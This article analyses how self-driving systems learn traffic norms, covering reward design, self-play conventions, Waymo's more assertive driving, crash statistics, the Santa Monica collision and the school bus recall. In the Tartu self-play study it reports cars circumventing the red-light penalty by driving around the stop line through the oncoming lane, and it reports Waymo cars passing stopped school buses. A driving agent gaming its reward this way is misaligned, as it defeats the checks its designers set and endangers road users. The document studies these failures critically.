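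Some researchers have moved to simpler rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that PPO, a common learning algorithm, failed to optimise a popular reward that sums many terms when it was trained on larger batches of data. They replaced it with a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes. An infraction either ends the drive or scales down the reward for progress. With this reward, PPO trained well on larger batches and clearly outperformed other reinforcement learning methods that used more complex rewards on a CARLA benchmark.

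A simpler reward is easier to inspect, but it doesn't necessarily pass the checks. If a crash halfway only ends the drive, the car keeps its credit for half the route, while a parked car has none. Multiplying that credit by a half still leaves a quarter, and no positive factor can bring it down to zero. As far as route completion goes, then, crashing halfway scores more than never leaving. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that their reward is for learning how to drive, and that somebody else decides whether the car should set out at all. The risk the car accepts to save time would still depend on it. (The next case, on self-play, also uses simple rewards.)

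A reward can also be too simple. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares its method with 11 others, including one whose reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Under that reward, a parked car gets the best possible score, and driving with any risk of a crash scores worse on average.

Other methods in the comparison use a vision-language model to score how well a scene matches a written description. LORD penalises the car when the scene resembles a description of a dangerous state, and VLM-RL also rewards resemblance to a safe one. These methods could cover norms that are hard to express as a formula, such as giving a nervous cyclist more room, but the descriptions still have to mention the norm. If they describe only danger, a driver stuck on a ramp doesn't affect the reward.

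Language models can also write the reward. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a method called Revolve, in which a language model produces candidate reward functions as Python code. The software tests each candidate on a small set of human-annotated drives, keeps the highest-scoring ones and prompts the model for new versions. A variant, Revolve-auto, labels the drives automatically and gives the language model summaries of how the car performed. *DriveMind* describes the resulting rewards as often unconventional but effective. It also warns that the code may be invalid or fit the test drives too closely, and that Revolve-auto may reinforce unintended biases.

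This is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise, done much faster. A person who tunes a reward by hand may try a few dozen versions, while software can try thousands and is more likely to find one that happens to suit the test drives. The annotations help because they bring in people's judgment of good driving. Revolve-auto loses part of that advantage because it labels its own drives.

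The checks work on any reward formula, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and Knox and colleagues say nearly all of them also apply to reward models learned from people. An engineer could score a successful drive, a crash and a parked car under each candidate formula and, before training, discard any that rank the crash above the parked car. To catch a formula that leaves out a term for people kept waiting, the engineer would have to add another pair of drives, such as one in which the cars on the ramp merge and one in which they never do.

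## Driving conventions that arise without human data

In the methods described so far, people supply the norms as recordings, judgments or formulas. But drivers who keep meeting each other all benefit from agreeing on who goes first, so conventions could also arise by trial and error. Self-play tests this in simulation by filling the roads with copies of one agent. The copies learn to share the road, though not always in a way a human driver would expect.

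### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 agents in each. The agents drive between random points on one of eight maps, which the software stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 versions. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

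One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent gets its own size, handling and reward weights at the start of an episode, and the network takes these as inputs, so one agent may drive cautiously while the next runs red lights. Agents can see each other's positions and speeds, but not each other's reward weights or destinations, so they have to be ready for any kind of driver.

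The reward has nine terms:

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Adds 1 point at each waypoint and at the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | Deducts the weight, plus 0.1 points per metre per second of speed | Random, 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Deducts the weight | Random, 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Deducts points for strong acceleration or jerk | Random, 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Favours driving in the lane's direction and near a preferred position in it | Random, small |
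| Speed | Adds a little for moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | Fixed, tiny |
| Reversing | Deducts a little | Random, small |
| Stop line | Deducts the weight for crossing the line at a red light | Random, 0 to 1 |
| Time | Deducts a little while the agent is moving | Fixed, tiny |

No reward term covers right of way or the delay an agent causes to others. It is unclear whether agents are penalised for ignoring stop signs, because the main text mentions such a penalty but the appendix describes one only for red lights.

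Some of the agents' tendency to wait results from the engineers' design choices. The time penalty stops when an agent stands still, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say makes agents more likely to wait at lights and intersections. They also cap red lights at 10 seconds during training, because the agents value later rewards less than earlier ones and could earn more by running a long one.

To teach the agents to drive defensively, the researchers make up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The other agents can't tell who these drivers are.

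Cars trained without human driving data needed a lot of practice to learn to merge. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After a billion training steps (counting each agent's steps separately), the cars avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.

### What the test scores cover

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three driving benchmarks without further training.

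| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier score in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | At most 94.3 |

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The researchers attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running a light. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five of these to be both avoidable and the car's fault. They published videos of these failures, so others can check those judgments.

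These results show that the policy copes with unfamiliar roads and traffic, but they are weaker evidence about whether it follows human conventions. Although nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real driving, a formula controls how the other cars speed up and slow down. The nuPlan score may not depend on self-play, since Jaeger and colleagues reached 93.1 on nuPlan without it, using a thousandth as much simulated experience.

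The paper reports more than 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. It cites about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But in the paper's test, the car shared the road only with copies of itself. The researchers gave all the copies cautious reward weights, removed the random variation in handling and made each car perceive itself as 10 cm larger on every side.

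The Gigaflow policy scored 0.62 for realism on a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. The recorded human driving scored 0.72, and a policy under which nobody moves scores 0.50, so Gigaflow got only slightly more than halfway from no movement to human driving.

### Two conventions at a narrow gap

Suppose a parked van blocks one lane of a narrow street, and two cars approaching from opposite directions can only pass it one at a time. Each cell in this invented table gives the reward of the car on the van's side first, then that of the car on the clear side.

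| | Clear-side car goes | Clear-side car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Van-side car goes** | −10, −10 | 10, 8 |
| **Van-side car waits** | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which one car always goes and the other always waits. The two cars' rewards add up to 18 in both. A car that is on each side equally often averages 9 points under either convention, so the reward favours neither.

Chance early in training can decide which rule the copies adopt. If clear-side cars happen to go less than about 36% of the time, a van-side car does better by going. As van-side cars go more often, clear-side cars have more reason to wait, and eventually every copy follows the same rule.

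Now suppose local drivers follow the opposite custom, in which the driver on the van's side waits. When the self-play car is on the van's side, it and the human both go, and the score is −10. When it is on the clear side, both wait, and the score is 0. The car performed perfectly with copies of itself, averaging 9, but it averages −5 with these drivers.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play agents have no initial reason to prefer one side of the road. They add that a car surrounded by copies of itself may drive closer to them than human comfort and reaction times would allow. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a 2026 benchmark paper, notes that self-play often overfits to the model's own habits.

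Gigaflow's randomised drivers make the car more careful, but they don't teach it which convention people use. If 10% of clear-side cars broke the convention and went, a van-side car would still average 8 points by going and 0.8 by waiting. Waiting would score higher only if more than 36% of clear-side cars broke the convention.

The table makes the problem look worse than it is, because real drivers can change their minds as they approach. In one test, the Gigaflow policy turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it didn't. A car that can react like this will more often hesitate or brake late than crash.

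### Who yields in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the cars had apparently learned an order of priority that did not depend on the markings.

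The reward had no penalty for crossing a stop line, partly because the map didn't distinguish yield signs from stop signs. In the CARLA tests, the cars often ran stop signs. Of the violations the researchers reviewed, 62% involved no other vehicle that the car had to deal with, which resembles the human habit of rolling through empty crossings, but 14% were dangerous failures to stop. The red-light penalty applied only to the lane entering the intersection, and some cars went around the line through the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty.

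The car behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, but a pedestrian may not see it that way.

These cars were much weaker drivers than Gigaflow's. Their network was about a tenth of the size, and the one in the staged tests had trained on 57 years of driving. On the standard CARLA routes it scored 29, against Gigaflow's 93. More training might fix some of the dangerous failures, but it wouldn't favour the legal order over another that works equally well when all the cars run copies of the same network.

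### A penalty for straying from people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky add human data to break such ties. (Vinitsky also worked on Gigaflow.) They first train a policy to imitate recorded driving, then train a second policy by self-play and penalise it for differing from the first. The second policy maximises the expected total of

reward − λ × D(human, policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

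D = sum over actions of human probability × log(human probability ÷ policy probability)

The probabilities depend on what the car can observe at that moment. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise. If it crashes or leaves the road, it is removed from the scene.

At the narrow gap, suppose the imitated policy waits on the van's side 90% of the time. A self-play policy that goes 95% of the time has a D of 2.38, while one that waits 95% of the time has a D of 0.02. Cornelisse and Vinitsky mostly report results with λ at 0.06, which would give penalties of 0.14 and 0.001 points. This small difference can determine which convention the copies settle on early in training. It would be too weak to change an established convention, because a van-side car that waited when every other copy acted as if it would go would lose 10 points. The penalty therefore has to apply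 from the start of training.

A weak penalty also lets the car avoid copying some of the mistakes in its data. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because the researchers had to estimate those actions from noisy positions. The policies trained with the penalty left the road 2% to 4% of the time.

The imitated policy learned from 200 scenes of 9 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short traffic recordings. The researchers used only the path of the vehicle that carried the sensors, because its position was the most accurate. They treat this as human driving, but it came from an automated vehicle. If software was driving in some scenes, the policy partly learned the driving style of Waymo's software.

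The paper's headline figures are a 93% goal rate and a 3% collision rate, measured among copies in the 200 training scenes. The results on 10,000 new scenes are weaker:

| Policy | Goal rate among copies | Collisions among copies | Goal rate among recorded drivers | Collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play only | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
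| Self-play with the penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

Without the penalty, the collision rate triples when recorded drivers replace the copies, as expected from the narrow-gap example. The penalty nearly halves that rate, but only to the level of plain imitation. The car does reach its destination far more often with the penalty than with plain imitation.

To measure realism, Cornelisse and Vinitsky gave each car the recorded driver's destination and calculated the car's average distance from that driver's position at the same moment. The average was 0.54 with the penalty and 1.32 without it. Pure imitation came closest, at 0.31.

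The recorded drivers don't react to the car, so some will hit it when a real person would have braked. This also hides failures such as two polite drivers each waiting for the other.

### How little human data is enough

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of self-play and varied the amount of human data. The reward was again simple, at +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This table shows how the car did among recorded drivers:

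| Human driving used | Collisions that were the car's fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data hardly helped. The human data also made crashes less severe. Across 10,000 scenes, pure self-play had about 50 at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph, compared with about one for the best policy with the penalty. However, the cars with human data left the road about twice as often as those without it, and they caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time in the 200 most difficult scenes.

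Much of the improvement probably comes from slowing down. Cars trained by pure self-play finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for cars trained with the penalty, because valuing early rewards more makes them rush. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the penalised cars kept more distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections, though they judged this from selected videos.

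Other self-play projects use different amounts of human data. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains on thousands of recorded scenes and takes the cars' starting states from them, but does not penalise cars for driving unlike people. *SPACeR* (2025) gets its reward for human-like driving from a large model of human driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues say was trained on all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo dataset.

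### Reinforcement learning on top of imitation

Developers can also train on human data first and add reinforcement learning afterwards. Recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake. According to *DAP* (2025), a paper on a driving planner, the errors of a car trained by imitation can build up and lead to collisions. *DriveFine* (2026) adds that imitation gives the model no bad examples to learn from.

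In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a general model first learns by imitation, and the software identifies cases where the model is likely to fail. Reinforcement learning then trains specialist corrections for those cases, and the system adds them to the general model. Poutine, which trained on Waymo's human ratings, also began with imitation. According to *DAP*, a system called ReCogDrive instead trains on the imitation and reinforcement objectives together.

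These systems take nearly all of their initial behaviour from people, so they are more likely to start with the local convention at the narrow gap. Whether they keep it depends on the other traffic in training. Breaking the convention will usually score badly among recorded drivers who follow it, but a car that trains among copies of itself, with no penalty for straying, can drift with them to a new one.

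These are research systems, and companies' cars may work differently. In its account of version 12, for instance, Tesla explains how it selected human clips but not what any later reinforcement learning rewarded.

### Practice without custom

The best argument for self-play is that it provides experience recordings can't. Half an hour of ordinary driving will almost certainly contain no crash. Self-play agents crash constantly at first and go on to meet millions of bad drivers, without putting anyone at risk. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, cars trained against recorded traffic also did worse among copies of themselves, which suggests that practising with cars that react makes a car more robust.

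*TerraZero* (2026), which uses no demonstrations, objects that imitation penalties tie a car to recorded behaviour when self-play could have found something better. The objection is fair for bad habits such as rolling stops. A clear reward can override a weak penalty, but if the reward doesn't cover stop signs, the human habit is the car's only guidance.

Without human data, engineers have to write more of the norms themselves. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards, which should make the simulated street more realistic, but someone still has to decide what to reward a pedestrian for. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a car to another city. Local customs are harder to include, because a map can show where the lanes narrow but not which driver usually waits there.

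A short recording from each city could supply common habits like that one but would probably miss rare ones. If drivers have to make way for an ambulance once every ten hours on average, a 30-minute sample has only about a 5% chance of including an example. The collision rates in the table above would hardly reveal the gap, because a car can fail to make way without hitting anything.

Engineers could write a reward for each rare norm instead. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising cars that drive past people waiting to cross, which is fairly easy to define. But they have not found a general way for software to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning that kind of behaviour from human data.

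## Waymo's move from timid to assertive driving

A self-driving car that hasn't learned the local driving norms can stop and let everyone else go first. This holds up the traffic behind and leaves the people in front unsure what the car will do, even though it looks safe. Waymo's robotaxis had a reputation for this kind of caution, and in late 2025 the company confirmed that it had been making them more assertive.

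### How caution brings a robot to a standstill

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines the freezing robot problem. A cautious robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids all of them. Once the crowd is dense enough, it finds no such path, so it stops or makes needless detours.

Trautman and Krause argued that more precise predictions would do little to help a robot through a crowd, even though vague ones rule out more space. Suppose several people walk towards a robot side by side, half a metre apart, and the robot needs a metre. Even if the software predicts exactly where each person would walk without the robot there, it finds no way through. Real pedestrians get through because everyone shifts a little to make room. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the robot and the people as jointly avoiding each other. On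 recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, their planner did about as well as the real pedestrians or better.

However, a self-driving car that relies on other drivers to make room must correctly predict whether they will. The Google car that hit a bus had reportedly predicted that the bus would yield.

Cars also misjudge who is yielding to whom. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied videos posted online of Waymo's cars and of Teslas running Full Self-Driving. Some cars failed to yield, and others failed to go when somebody yielded to them. In one scene, a family at the kerb waved a car on as it slowed, but it stopped anyway. When it set off, the family had begun to cross, so it had to stop again. People treat slowing down as an offer to let them go first, so a car that slows only as a precaution misleads them. The videos can't show how often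 this happens, because people choose which rides to post.

### A pedestrian who knows the car will stop

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, argues that people will take advantage of a car that always yields. He treats the crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but neither wants a collision. This version uses invented numbers and lists the pedestrian's reward first and the car's second.

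| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

As at the narrow gap, there are two Nash equilibria. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes.

The pedestrian's choice depends on q, the chance that the car won't stop. Stepping out loses 1,000 × q points on average and waiting loses 1, so stepping out is better only if q is below 1 in 1,000. If one human driver in 100 is too drunk, distracted or rushed to stop, stepping out loses 10 points on average, so the pedestrian waits.

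If an automated car always yields, q is zero and the pedestrian does best by crossing every time. The threat of a collision isn't credible, because no company could sell a car that occasionally runs someone over to deter other pedestrians from crossing.

On a busy street the result could resemble freezing. Suppose each pedestrian takes 8 seconds to cross, and pedestrians arrive at random and never wait for a gap. A car that pulls up just as one of them steps out then has to wait until the crosswalk is empty:

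| Average time between pedestrians | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 107 seconds |

Millard-Ball thinks this might make neighbourhoods better places to walk, although slow trips could put people off automated cars. Pedestrians who "take advantage" at a crosswalk where they have the right of way may also just be exercising that right.

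His prediction assumes that pedestrians trust the car to see them. In the example, a 1 in 500 chance that the car doesn't see them would make them wait. Many pedestrians are also too polite to hold up a car for no reason.

Without adding much real risk, a car can make people less sure that it will stop, for instance by creeping forward while ready to brake. This bluff may lose its effect over time, as a similar tactic mostly did in the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues.

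### What Waymo changed and what people saw

Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there. Ludwick said that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

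The evidence for particular behaviours varies a good deal:

| Behaviour | Who described it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Ludwick | Intended |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the car | The pedestrian | No comment on the incident |
| Two cars changing lanes at the same time in a tunnel | A driver behind them | No comment on the incident |
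| Rolling through a stop sign | A woman who had heard about it from a friend | Says its cars are designed to stop fully |
| Making a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it | Two police officers who saw it | An operator apologised and said Waymo would look into it |

The U-turn is the best supported of the apparent violations because officers saw it and pulled the car over, whereas the rolling stop is known only from hearsay. California police could not cite a driverless car at the time, though Bindley noted that the law was about to change.

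SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) also described the crosswalk behaviour, six months earlier. It recounts a ride that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took with the *San Francisco Chronicle* to observe the change. The cars had begun rolling forward when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Human drivers often do this, even though it is technically illegal.

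electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists illegal U-turns and rolling stops and says Waymo confirmed "these observations". That goes further than Bindley's article, in which Ludwick confirmed the new style but wouldn't discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking.

Ludwick's example of the delivery truck shows why Waymo can't tell its cars to obey every rule. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and a car stuck behind the truck has to break one of these rules. A rulebook could settle this by ranking the two. The example doesn't help justify the U-turn, because Ludwick named no competing rule that would have required it.

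Ludwick's broader reason is sound but limited. At the four-way stop, a car whose reward ignored the drivers queuing behind it could freeze. But starting early at a crosswalk saves those drivers perhaps a second and makes the pedestrian feel hurried. Neither Ludwick's remarks nor the anecdotes include a measure of how much disruption the old style caused or how much the new one prevents.

Waymo also hasn't explained how it made the change, beyond referring to regular software updates. Engineers could have reduced the penalty for delaying other people, written new rules by hand, or trained on more assertive human driving. Better predictions could also make a car bolder without any change to its objective, because it would detect sooner that somebody was yielding. So the cars' more human-like driving isn't evidence that they learned it from people.

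### Crashes per million miles

Waymo's main evidence that its cars drive well is how rarely they crash. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

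Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, instead read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a preprint that has not yet completed peer review.

| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
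| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| What counts | Crashes with any reported injury | Crashes that people would report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a rate 95% below the human one.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 for the same city's urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to the busiest streets, which is reasonable if its cars spend most of their time there. Teoh and colleagues found that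 Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% below even the lower benchmark.

In the newest peer-reviewed comparison, Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied Waymo's method to 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Comparing the two sets of Waymo figures also gives a rough check on the new driving style, because Waymo's cars drove nearly four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles after that study.

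| Crashes that injured | Reduction at 56.7 million miles | Reduction at 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclists | 82% | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 82% |

If assertive driving had injured many more people, the second column should look worse than the first. It doesn't, which is reassuring, but Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, so a small increase after one update could be hidden in the total. The study by Teoh and colleagues ends before the change that Bindley reported, so it can't be used to check for such an increase.

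Raw crash counts are a poor measure of driving style because they also depend on fleet size. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo lists seven crashes that injured pedestrians over 271.3 million miles. A crash rate includes only encounters that end in contact, so it leaves out pedestrians who had to hurry out of a car's way. If Waymo's cars made one pedestrian hurry every 100 miles, that would be about 2.7 million people over the same distance, and the crash rate would not change as long as they all got out of the way.

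The rate is also a poor measure of whether the cars obey the law. The U-turn in San Bruno did not cause a crash. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo also reported no collisions when it recalled cars that had passed stopped school buses.

Excessive caution is just as hard to see in the data. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. It notes that such delays rarely appear in the reports companies file with the government.

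Some rear-end crashes may reflect Waymo's old timid style. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Sudden or unexpected stops could explain part of the gap. However, any car can be hit while waiting at a red light, and the 40% reduction is based on only 13 crashes, so it could be due to chance.

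To judge courtesy, researchers would need other measures, such as how often people brake or step back because of the car and how long it holds up traffic behind it. Traffic violations per million miles would be a better measure of lawfulness. All of these would need a human benchmark too, since human drivers also roll through stop signs and hurry pedestrians.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

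The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left, with nobody inside, and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV in front, into the Waymo car's lane. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Accounts differ on the position of the vehicle that hid the child. Waymo and NHTSA describe a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB places the vehicle, a Suburban, in the queue. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

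Waymo presented the outcome as a success for its technology. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes its statement that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures are Waymo's own.

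According to Education Week (2026), Waymo said the figure for the human driver came from its "peer-reviewed model". Peer review of a model doesn't mean outsiders have checked the inputs for this collision. Still, it is entirely plausible that software reacts faster than a person. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, starting about 0.3 seconds earlier reduces the speed at which the car hits her from 14 mph to 6 mph.

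### Which human is the standard

Waymo's comparison appears to start the human driver at 17 mph as well. A driver who saw a school at drop-off time, a line of stopped cars and children on foot might already have slowed down.

Basic physics gives an estimate of how much that would matter. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. For Waymo's car, the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253 before it reached the girl. For the human driver in the company's model, it would have fallen by 17² − 14² = 93. The last three rows below apply those amounts to slower approaches, assuming that she appears at the same distance ahead and the driver brakes just as hard.

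| Driver | Speed on approach | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, according to the company | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human in the company's model | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Attentive human who has already slowed down | 11 mph | At most about 5 mph |
| Attentive human who has slowed down further | 9 mph | Stops in time |
| Waymo's car at a lower speed | 15 mph | Stops in time |

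(The 5 mph is an upper limit because a slower driver also covers less ground before starting to brake.)

The car did far better than an attentive human travelling at the same speed. A human who had slowed to 11 mph would have done at least as well as the car, and one who had slowed to 9 mph would not have hit her. By the same calculation, the car could have avoided her if it had been travelling 2 mph slower, at 15 mph.

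The NTSB says the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. So the car was well under the limit where it hit the girl, but it was going faster than the limit that had applied moments earlier.

BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* states the stricter standard, under which a human driver would know that children near a street behave unpredictably and that a double-parked SUV makes them harder to see. This norm is prescriptive, and many drivers may not meet it. Without recordings of how fast people drive past that school in the morning, nobody can say whether 17 mph was unusual. Slowing down also causes a modest delay, since covering 100 metres at 9 mph instead of 17 takes about 12 seconds longer.

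Waymo's crash comparisons use a third standard, the average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says this comparison shows how its cars affect present-day traffic, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers alone. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate benchmark, but say that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the average describes how people drive rather than how well they could.

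Near a school, a driver who slows down beforehand is a better standard than one who brakes fast, because a child may be hidden from view and fast braking only helps once she is visible.

### What investigators are asking

Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A faster reaction would not settle that question, because it concerns how the car approached the scene. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

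In a follow-up request, NHTSA asked how the cars identify school zones, choose a speed there, and detect children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under each question is blank.

The answers would help show whether the software failed to recognise that children were nearby, or recognised them and still planned to drive at 17 mph because its objective or a hand-written speed rule gave them too little weight. According to Axios, Waymo said the car performed exactly as planned, which would point to the second explanation if the approach speed was part of the plan. No published evidence connects that speed to the more assertive style.

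The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it issued its preliminary report in March 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from November 9, 2026, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome.

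## Waymo's school bus recall

Drivers have almost no discretion around a stopped school bus. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), NHTSA says that all 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the arm was still out. Waymo says the cars were making way for the bus, though to a bystander this would have looked like impatience.

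### From courtesy to a traffic violation

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted on December 10, 2025. The decision went wrong in four steps:

1. Waymo had given its cars features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. The software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
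3. With the new method, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it might be in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features in step 1 were in the software before August but did not cause this behaviour until the predictions changed. They caused it then because the software did not reliably prioritise staying stopped over getting out of the way.

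To illustrate the same decision with invented numbers, suppose a car loses 5 points for passing a stop arm. If it stays, it loses 10 points multiplied by the chance that it is impeding a priority vehicle.

| Prediction method | Estimated chance of impeding | Stay stopped | Drive on | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | −1 | −5 | Stays |
| New | 70% | −7 | −5 | Drives on |

The car drives on whenever it estimates the chance is above 50%. The weights are the same in both rows, so a team that tested them with the old predictions might have found nothing wrong.

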